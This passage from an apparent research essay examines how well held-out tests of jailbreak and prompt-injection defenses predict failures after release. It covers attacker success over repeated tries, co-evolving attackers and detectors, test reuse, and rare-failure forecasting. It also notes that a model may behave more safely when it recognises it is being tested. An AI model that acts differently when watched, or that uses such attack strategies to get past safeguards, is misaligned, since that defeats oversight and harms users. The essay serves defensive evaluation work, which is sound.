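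The ranking of two attackers can also depend on how many tries they get. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program that randomly changes letters and capitalization did worse on a single try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack suffixes. By 15 tries the program had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2%. A company that chose its final attacker from single-try results would have picked the one that is weaker when an adversary can make many tries.

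Feng and colleagues assume that tries at the same request are independent, so their method is better suited to attackers who repeat themselves than to attackers who learn. Learning makes the success rate climb faster as tries add up. If the chance per try is 1% for the first 50 tries and 2% for the next 50, the chance of success within 100 tries is 78%, compared with 63% if it stays at 1% per try.

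How long attackers keep improving seems to vary between tests. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, success was still rising after 15 rounds. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by the Italian institute AI4I (2026), nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote prompts after refusals, usually within one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. When success levels off early, the remaining goals may be very hard or this particular attacker may have exhausted its methods, and only testing with a different attacker can show which.

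A useful report gives the share of attack goals reached after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 tries, up to the limit of the test, with a separate curve for each attacker and each setting where the defense will run. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 tries in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-try rate to 57.1%.

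The average number of tries is a poor substitute for the curve, because attacks that never succeeded have no final count. Qi and colleagues count each of those as 60 tries, which gives DARWIN-Attack an average of 28.2 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Successful attacks alone averaged about 19. With a limit of 600 tries, the overall average could have been much higher for the same attacker and model.

### Saved attackers against saved defenses

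*DARWIN* describes a way to track a defense and its attackers as both improve. DARWIN-Attack keeps a pool of strategies for disguising requests, some collected from public sources and others made by combining or altering existing ones. A detector called DARWIN-Guard trains on the resulting attacks, and DARWIN-Attack then uses the detector's responses to choose and refine strategies for the next round. The detector also trains on harmless prompts in the same disguises, so that it can't simply learn to flag disguises.

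Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the detector at seven stages, when the pool held 50, 75, 100, 125, 150, 175 and 200 strategies. They ran every saved attacker against every saved detector on HarmBench, for a total of 49 pairings. The detector stayed fixed, while the attacker could adapt within its 60 tries per request.

This matrix shows whether the attackers improved, by comparing them against one detector, and whether the defense improved, by comparing detectors against one attacker. Testing each detector only against the attacker from its own stage could hide both kinds of progress, because the success rate might stay at 50% while both sides became much stronger. The attacker saved at 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the detector saved at 50. Later detectors resisted earlier attackers better, so training on new attacks had not made them worse at detecting old ones.

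However, all the attackers in the matrix share a lineage that the detector had trained against. For a separate test, Qi and colleagues held some attack families, defined by mechanism, out of both programs' development. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also new to both programs, and kept the results that preserved the original intent.

The detector saved at 50 strategies missed 54% of these attacks, and the one saved at 200 missed 26%. A comparison detector trained against an attacker whose pool grew without feedback from the detector missed 38%, and another trained against a fixed pool of 50 strategies missed 49%. Training against a changing attacker therefore seems to have helped with unfamiliar attacks too. But the finished DARWIN-Guard missed only 5% of harmful prompts on average across nine public benchmarks, so it looked much better on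 those benchmarks than on the reserved families.

Qi and colleagues generated the reserved attacks once and used the same prompts at every stage, so the attacks did not adapt to the detector. "Unseen" means only that Qi and colleagues did not use these attacks in their own training. DARWIN-Guard began as Qwen3Guard, an existing detector whose makers may have trained it on similar attacks. The matrix has adaptive attackers of a familiar kind and the reserved set has unfamiliar attacks that can't adapt, so neither includes an unfamiliar attacker who adapts, as group B does. Running the six rival attack programs against the finished DARWIN-Guard would come closer to group B.

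### How a test wears out

A company that runs group B's saved attacks on every new version of its detector will gradually fit the detector to them, even if it never trains on them, because each score influences which version the developers keep and what they try next. The correction described earlier for comparing m candidates assumes that the developers chose all the candidates before seeing any results, so it fails when they use earlier results to design the next candidate.

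Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show the danger of reusing a held-out set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. From these, the analyst picked the 500 with the strongest correlations in training and combined their votes into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set. Each selected feature correlated slightly with the held-out labels by luck, and combining the features added up these chance correlations.

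Their remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. It compares a classifier's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, it stops returning scores. In the experiment with random data, this prevented the false result.

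A modern detector may score almost perfectly on its training data, so nearly every comparison would use some of the budget. A company could submit the detector's score on the validation families instead of its training score, since Dwork and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any initial estimate.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to inflate scores on public leaderboards, where people can submit repeatedly and see their scores. It requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. Someone submits 200 lists of random labels, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each prompt. The vote will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any other.

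The Ladder mechanism releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. If the best miss rate so far is 20% and the margin is one percentage point, the developers of a detector that misses 19.6% see "20%" again. They can't tell whether their last change helped a little or hurt. With n test examples and k submissions, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, so it stays limited even after thousands of submissions.

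Neither method keeps a test valid indefinitely. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, the amount of test data sufficient for the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The guarantees also assume that test examples are independent, but attacks from the same family are not.

Both methods limit only what developers can learn from scores. Developers can learn much more from a remark such as "you failed on the encoded prompts". In Akhi's experiment, 24 training examples were enough to make two withheld attack types familiar, and developers who know the name of a type can write that many in an afternoon.

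### Does the evidence from image benchmarks carry over?

Researchers have reused some tests for years with little sign of this problem. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They divide the change in a classifier's error between the old and new tests into three parts:

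total change = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap comes from fitting classifiers to the old test set, and the distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new images. Sampling error was at most about one percentage point on the new ImageNet test set, far too small to explain the drop in accuracy.

The team compared many classifiers to distinguish the other two. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old test, newer classifiers should have lost some of their advantage on the new one. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the advantage grew. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while that of the best classifier on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and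 that adaptivity was an unlikely cause.

Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test can do so little harm because people who look at it only to see whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. In a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, they found little overfitting.

This is reassuring for a company that keeps its attacks hidden and looks only at total scores, but much less so when the attack list is public. Image researchers saw their scores on the test images but generally did not train on them. Developers of defenses often train on every public attack they can find, which Recht and colleagues would count as the extreme case of adaptivity. The same group's earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), left open whether other tasks, such as language modeling, would be equally resistant to overfitting.

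*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten detectors from seven organizations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. The paper suggests that the detectors may have been trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may also be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. Recht and colleagues' comparison would help distinguish these explanations. The detectors should keep roughly the same ranking if the new prompts are just harder, whereas those with the most exposure to public prompts should fall furthest if training on them caused the drop.

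*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap for Protect AI's detector, which had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, where it caught none of the harmful prompts. *GuardNet* attributes the gap to memorization, but it may mostly show that the two tests measure different things. Protect AI built its detector to find injected instructions, and JBB-Behaviors consists of plainly worded harmful and harmless requests that don't contain any.

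### Private tests, renewed tests and bounties

Organizers can keep a test useful for longer by hiding it, replacing it regularly or inviting new attackers. All three choices make results harder to reproduce, each in a different way.

| Design | What stays secret | What outsiders can repeat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test | The attacks, for as long as the test is in use | Nothing, unless the keeper runs it for them | Nobody outside can find errors in it |
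| Renewed test | Each edition, until its release | Older editions | Editions differ in difficulty |
| Bounty or public challenge | The attackers' methods, until they submit | Successful attacks, if the organizer publishes them | Turnout and skill vary, and failures may go unrecorded |

*M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses the private design. Its makers publish a leaderboard and a few sample items but withhold the test itself, because nobody can undo the damage once a model has trained on test items. Outsiders therefore have to trust the makers' scoring. When a private test targets a hosted model, the tester also has to send the attacks to the company that hosts it. The tester needs an agreement that the company won't keep them, or has to run the model on separate computers.

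Holding out test environments gives partial protection. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic had professional attackers try to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of training. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If these are the same environments, Anthropic knew while building Opus 5 where Opus 4.8 had failed, and that knowledge could have influenced its choices even if it never trained on them. Even if the 129 were a fresh random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

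Some organizers renew a test on a schedule. LiveBench, a general benchmark, adds questions from recent sources every month. Others wait until a test is no longer useful. TechFeed reports that after Claude models had nearly saturated an older prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes built a new one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attack patterns. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.0% on Opus 5.

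Those two figures are comparable because both come from the new test. Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable, since Anthropic helped build the benchmark and those companies may not have. The results also depend on whether anyone tuned the attacks to Opus 5, because saved attacks often fail on a model they weren't made for.

To compare editions, an organizer can run the same frozen defense on both. If an old detector misses 20% of attacks in last year's edition and 30% in this year's, a new detector that misses 25% this year is better than the old one, even though its score looks worse than last year's 20%.

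Bounties and public challenges bring in attackers whom the developers have never met. They work best for finding any failure at all, as in the 2025 competition run by Nasr and colleagues. But organizers can't calculate a success rate if they hear only about successful attacks.

Willison (2026) describes a 2026 challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Irarrázaval spent $500 on model use, and Google suspended an account because of the volume of email.

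Participants averaged only three tries each, and many may have sent the same well-known tricks, so the 6,000 failures are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Without safeguards, attacks on the same model in the graphical-interface test had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th try. The two results are compatible because the tasks, the instructions and the attackers' persistence all differed. A crowd of casual attackers can't replace a few persistent ones, and nobody can reassemble the same crowd to test the next version.

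## What held-out results can predict about failures after release

A held-out result measures how a defense performs against existing attacks. A company that uses it to forecast failures after release also assumes something about how attackers will respond to the defense. Researchers have tried to state that assumption mathematically since the early days of spam filters.

### Data that depend on the classifier

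*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Spammers had beaten early filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. When engineers updated the filters, spammers found new tricks. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling drift don't solve this problem, because they let the data change over time but not in ways that depend on the classifier.

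In the game, every change to an email costs the spammer something. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the email past the filter, and makes them if they cost less than the delivered email is worth. An email changed so much that it no longer sells the product is worth nothing. The filter's designer can work out these changes in advance and adjust the filter if both sides know each other's costs and the spammer knows how the filter works. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it.

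*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a similar game in which the designer publishes a classifier first and the people being classified then respond. In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

The same reasoning applies to a detector. Suppose it scores prompts from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50. In a held-out test, 2% of attacks score 50 or less, and another 30% score between 50 and 70. Attackers can reword a prompt to lower its score by up to 20 points without stopping the attack from working. After release, they reword the attacks in that 30%, and the miss rate rises from 2% to 32%. The company could bring it back to 2% by lowering the threshold to 30, but the detector would then also flag every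 benign prompt that scores between 30 and 50.

The company can calculate all this before release only if it knows about the 20 points. Hardt and colleagues likewise assume that the designer knows the cost function for changes. For one broad class of cost functions, they give an efficient method that gets close to the best possible accuracy. For cost functions in general, they prove that even getting close is computationally intractable.

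A rough estimate of how hard it is for attackers to disguise their inputs may be enough to help. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a classifier built on such estimates did better than a standard one even when the estimates were inaccurate and spammers changed little. But there was a limit to how easy disguising spam could become, since a spammer who removes the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of the message. The difficulty of disguising a jailbreak is harder to estimate, and it can drop to almost nothing when someone posts a working script.

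### What a bound on later risk requires

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the problem without modeling anyone's costs. They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. Their measure of a model's performance is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of the loss ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θ)

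If a detector is scored only on attacks, with a loss of 1 for each attack it misses and 0 for each it catches, its performative risk is its miss rate after release. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes adversarial attacks among the problems the performative prediction framework covers.

A held-out test uses attacks collected while some older defense φ was in place, or no defense at all. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, separates the two effects:

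PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

Here Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from D. The held-out test estimates the first term. The bracketed term is how much releasing the new defense changes the risk. It is positive if attackers adapt, and it could be negative if the defense drives the most skilled attackers to another product.

To turn a test score into a limit on later risk, the company has to limit the bracket. One way is to assume that at most a share δ of attacks will change in response to the defense. Even if the detector misses all the changed attacks, then

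miss rate after release ≤ miss rate on the old attacks + δ

If the held-out miss rate is 2% and δ is 10%, the miss rate after release is at most 12%, plus the margin for sampling error. But the held-out attacks contain no information about δ, because the attackers who wrote them had never encountered the new defense.

Perdomo and colleagues assume instead that similar models produce similar data. They measure the difference between two distributions by the earth mover's distance W₁, the smallest average distance that one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

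W₁( D(θ), D(φ) ) ≤ ε × ‖θ − φ‖

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the two models' settings. If the loss also changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves, a bound follows directly:

PR(θ) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) + L × ε × ‖θ − φ‖

These conditions are hard to justify for attacks on a detector. A detector with a threshold catches a prompt that scores just above the threshold and misses a nearly identical prompt that scores just below it, so no finite L applies to its misses. Attackers also look for small changes that have large effects. A small change to the defense can have a large effect on attackers too, for example when it blocks the most popular jailbreak script and everyone who used that script moves to another. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction relies on such smoothness assumptions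 instead of a model of what people want.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever someone uses it. But attackers learn and share what they find, so a defense may face different attacks in its sixth month than in its first.

Retraining does not remove the need for these assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining on the data produced by the previous model converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and the data do not change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a small detector can learn to block encoded prompts or role-play prompts but not both, and attackers use whichever works. Each month the company retrains the detector on last month's attacks and it gets a nearly perfect score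 on the ones held out, but then the attackers switch and it misses nearly everything.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Even if attackers never change their methods, a small test can miss failures that appear once millions of people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests with none. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The team calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. It shows how close a query came to working, while a test with one answer per query shows only whether that answer was harmful.

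The forecast has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, between 100 and 1,000 in most of the experiments, from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate p for each query, either by generating many answers or by computing the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
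4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The fitted line is ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where the slope a is negative. The team chose a line because extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts one for many distributions.

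For example, suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, −ln p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query among 10,000 should therefore work about 4.6% of the time, the most dangerous among 100,000 about 13%, and the most dangerous among a million about 26%.

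Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. They used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

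The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

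Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team generated at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a telltale word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.17. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

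The forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many queries from a cheap attacking model and fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast found the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, this method was right 79% of the time.

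All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That was true in the experiments because one generator wrote both. If users change their queries in response to refusals, the line describes a distribution that their queries no longer come from. Even resending a query invalidates the forecast of total risk, which assumes one answer per query. In the example above, someone who found the most effective of the 10,000 queries and sent it 50 times would have about a 91% chance of getting a harmful answer.

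The forecast fits less well when a user rewrites a query after each refusal, because the new wording may work far more often than anything in the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt this way and leave the effect to later work. They suggest recomputing the forecasts on live queries, which would at least add new kinds of query to the sample once people had started sending them.

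### Estimating how many attacks will be new

A related question is how often attacks will belong to families that the company has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate answers it with a simple count. If n is the number of recorded attacks and f₁ is the number of families that appear exactly once, then

chance that the next attack is from a new family ≈ f₁ / n

If 200 recorded attacks include 12 families seen exactly once, the chance that the next attack comes from an unrecorded family is about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate comes from removing each attack in turn and checking whether its family appears among the other 199. The family is missing only if the removed attack was its sole example, which is true of 12 of the 200 attacks.

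*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows this estimate from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. The paper applies it to fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Each distinct behavior of the software, such as running a particular piece of code, counts as a species. Because a fault that has not yet appeared would be a new behavior, the chance that the next input reveals one is at most the chance that it produces any new behavior.

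Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, also gives formulas for looking further ahead. They use f₂, the number of families seen exactly twice, to estimate the number of unseen families, f₀:

f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

new families in the next m attacks ≈ f₀ × [ 1 − ( 1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁) )^m ]

If six families in the company's record appear twice, f₀ is 144/12, or 12 unseen families. The company should expect seven or eight of them among the next 200 attacks. By then, the chance that an attack belongs to a new family would have fallen from 6% to about 2%.

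A leave-one-family-out test measures the miss rate on new families, and the estimate can add what share of attacks will come from them. Suppose the detector misses 5% of attacks from known families and 60% of those from new ones, as in the earlier example of a split by time. If 6% of attacks come from new families, the overall miss rate is 0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 60%, or 8.3%.

This calculation depends on what counts as a family. If the company treated every script as a separate family, far more families would appear only once, and the estimated share of new families would rise. Many of those "new" attacks would also be easy to catch, because they resemble old ones. The company can combine the two numbers in one formula only if it uses the same grouping for the Good–Turing count as for the withheld families.

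Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from cases that a developer has never seen to cases seen too rarely. Their blind-spot mass is the share of future cases that belong to states with fewer than τ recorded examples:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with fewer than τ examples

where P(x) is the chance that a future case is in state x. A state could be a type of movement recorded by a wearable sensor, a hospital diagnosis or an attack family. Overall accuracy is then

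accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered states + B × accuracy on the rest

Pal and colleagues say that this sets an upper limit on accuracy, but it does so only with an added assumption about how badly a model does on rare states. A model that generalizes well could be accurate on both rare and common states.

They report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5, both for wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. They calculated these figures from the observed frequencies rather than with the Good–Turing estimate, so the 95% is the share of existing records in states with one to four examples and excludes states that never appeared. It also depends on how finely they divided the data. In another set of sensor recordings, they went from 14 states to 78 by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity. With fine enough divisions, every record would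 be unique and the blind-spot mass would be 100% for any dataset.

No one was trying to evade a model in either dataset. A company with a record of attacks can still use the measure as a warning about its per-family results. If a third of recent attacks come from families with fewer than five examples, the company knows little about its miss rate on that third.

### When the search adapts

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next attack comes from the same distribution as the recorded attacks. A successful defense makes this unlikely, because attackers whose methods no longer work have a reason to find new methods. If they do, the share of attacks from new families could rise well above 6% soon after release.

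Researchers have measured this kind of error in fuzzing. Blackbox fuzzers generate inputs without learning from earlier ones. Greybox fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make variations on it, so they get better at finding faults as they run. Böhme's first study found that the estimates from ecology worked fairly well even for a greybox fuzzer. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk when applied to greybox fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

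The same error can occur with a human attacker. Suppose a tester has failed 1,000 times. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of success on the next try would be below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But the last few tries may have produced partial answers that show the tester what to change, so the chance on the next try could be 5%.

Correcting for this is difficult even when the search program is fully known. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) used eight programs to test estimators of the chance that the next input reaches new code. One existing estimator for greybox fuzzing was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Another was too high, typically by a factor of about 70. Their own version reduced that factor to about 33.

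The plain Good–Turing estimate was too high for blackbox fuzzing because one input can reach hundreds of connected pieces of code at once, and the estimate counts each piece as a separate discovery. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that made at least one discovery, which cut the median error to a fifth. The company would make the same mistake if it counted a jailbreak that combines three new techniques as three new attacks.

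Even a correct estimate applies only to certain attackers. Böhme describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, finds something the tester did not. The estimate excludes faults that the tester's program cannot generate or recognize. A long search of an AI defense by one team of attackers therefore puts a limit on the risk from similar teams, but provides little information about the risk from a team with a different method.

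If two teams search for flaws separately, a company might try to estimate how many remain from the overlap between their findings. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are the same, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 flaws in total. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives two reasons why this fails for fuzzing. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the two samples are not independent. Teams that start from the same published jailbreaks will find many of the same flaws, which makes the estimated total too low.

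Spring goes further and argues that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in modern software may be unlimited for practical purposes. The argument starts from Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. A general procedure for listing every vulnerable state of every program would solve the halting problem, so none can exist. Real computers are finite, but the number of possible states of a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits. Spring therefore advises organizations to focus on fast patches and resilient systems, and not to expect to find the last flaw.

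However, the number of flaws does not determine the rate of failures. Software could have endless vulnerabilities that are so hard to find that attackers almost never succeed. Spring's argument is a good reason to distrust a claim that a defense has no failures left, but it is less useful for forecasting how long attackers will need to find the next one.

### Results before and after release

To find out directly what a test predicts, a developer can record the result, release the defense unchanged and count its failures. It is hard to find even one developer that has published a forecast of attack success and later reported how often real attackers succeeded against the same version.

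Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers come close, because several groups attacked successive versions. The system screens a model's inputs and outputs with classifiers trained on synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden content. In the first test, a bounty program, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. In an automated test, 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against the new version, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers.

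In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of the system for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the earlier bounty, in which 183 people found no universal jailbreak. Even if each of them had a 1-in-339 chance of finding one, there would have been a 58% chance that they all failed. At 95% confidence, the bounty was compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% per person, which would have meant about five successes among the 339.

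This comparison is only approximate, since the versions, questions and prizes differed and the participants were not random draws from one population. It still shows that a clean result from 183 people rules out little. The 4.4% would have been no better as a forecast, because it is a rate per synthetic prompt, while the challenge depended on whether anyone could find a method that worked repeatedly.

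Later work on the system also found that attackers could disguise an answer that was harmful only in context, because the first classifiers judged outputs without the rest of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, no attacker got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. That result is again from a test, and nobody outside the company knows how many attackers have tried since release.

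The same study also compared false alarms on stored data with those in live use. For the two earlier systems, the refusal rates on stored WildChat conversations were about 1.4 and 2.6 times the rates on production traffic. Ordinary users, unlike attackers, have little reason to study the detector and change what they write, which makes false alarms easier to forecast.

Each update to Sangfor's guardrail did far better on the threat it was built for than on the next one. However, those scores come from test sets made for each threat, so they don't measure failure rates in live traffic.

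System cards, which developers publish with new models, contain many results from before release, such as the success rate of prompt injections within 200 tries that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Incident reports describe particular failures after release but usually omit the number of similar attacks that failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them or compare them with the system card's figures.

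Developers also have trouble counting the attacks their own defenses miss. In the earlier chatbot example, 100 of the 1,000,000 inputs are attacks. If the detector misses two of them, a team that reviews 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged inputs has about a 2% chance of finding either one.

The team can improve its estimate by reviewing more of the inputs it finds suspicious, but then it must correct for the uneven sampling. Böhme suggests a method from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which counts each missed attack in the sample as one divided by its chance of being sampled. Suppose the team reviews all of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged inputs and a random 1% of the others. Three missed attacks in the first group count as three, and one in the second group counts as 100, for an estimated total of 103. If the random sample had omitted that one attack, the estimate would have been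 three. The team would need a large sample, or several months of reviews, before it could compare such an estimate with a test score.

### Which predictions the evidence supports

The best-supported prediction is **that a failure exists**, because one successful attack proves it. The attack may not keep working unchanged. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks against the model those attacks had originally beaten, some failed, as did some of Zahran and colleagues' jailbreaks when only the date changed. But a developer who has seen a defense fail should expect some version of the attack to work after release, unless the defense changes. A test without failures supports no comparable prediction, as the public challenge showed.

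**Which of two defenses is weaker.** Rankings can hold up better than scores when the test changes, as they did for the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested. Attackers make rankings less stable. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, spotlighting was the weakest of seven defenses on Gemini and the strongest on GPT-5 Mini under the same kind of search. A ranking is most likely to hold after release if the company tests both defenses with several attackers on the model it will use. If different attackers produce different rankings, the company has no good basis for predicting which defense will do better.

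**How much effort a break takes.** An adaptive test gives an upper limit on the effort needed by attackers at least as capable as the testers. If the testers needed 40 tries, an equally skilled attacker with the same access should usually need about that many or fewer, since the attacker may also have learned from published work. Estimates for larger budgets also have some support. Feng and colleagues accurately forecast results at 1,000 tries from results at 100, but for attackers who repeat themselves. The fuzzing studies suggest that such forecasts will tend to overstate the effort needed by attackers who learn.

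The malware studies give good reason to expect performance to decline after release, since detectors got worse over time in several large collections. The studies are much less useful for predicting how fast it will decline. DREBIN's scores fell, partly recovered and fell again, so a company that extended the trend from one period would have been badly wrong about the next. For jailbreak detectors, the main evidence is *JailbreaksOverTime*, whose dates are mostly simulated. A rolling evaluation on a company's own records is probably the best available forecast, but it relies on attackers responding to the next version about as quickly as they did to earlier ones.

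Companies and their users most want to predict how often failures will occur, but held-out results support this prediction the least. The number of failures is the number of attack attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, and a held-out test measures neither for future attackers. One attacker who keeps resending a prompt that works can cause hundreds of failures while the detector and its test score stay the same. A language model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would in ordinary use, so its failure rate in a test could be too low even if the attacks were realistic.

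A company can forecast the rate more confidently for a narrower group. For users who paste known jailbreaks unchanged, a recent held-out sample of those prompts should predict the detector's miss rate fairly well for a few weeks. To predict the number of failures, the company also needs to know how many such users it has and how persistent they are, which it can learn only from its own traffic.
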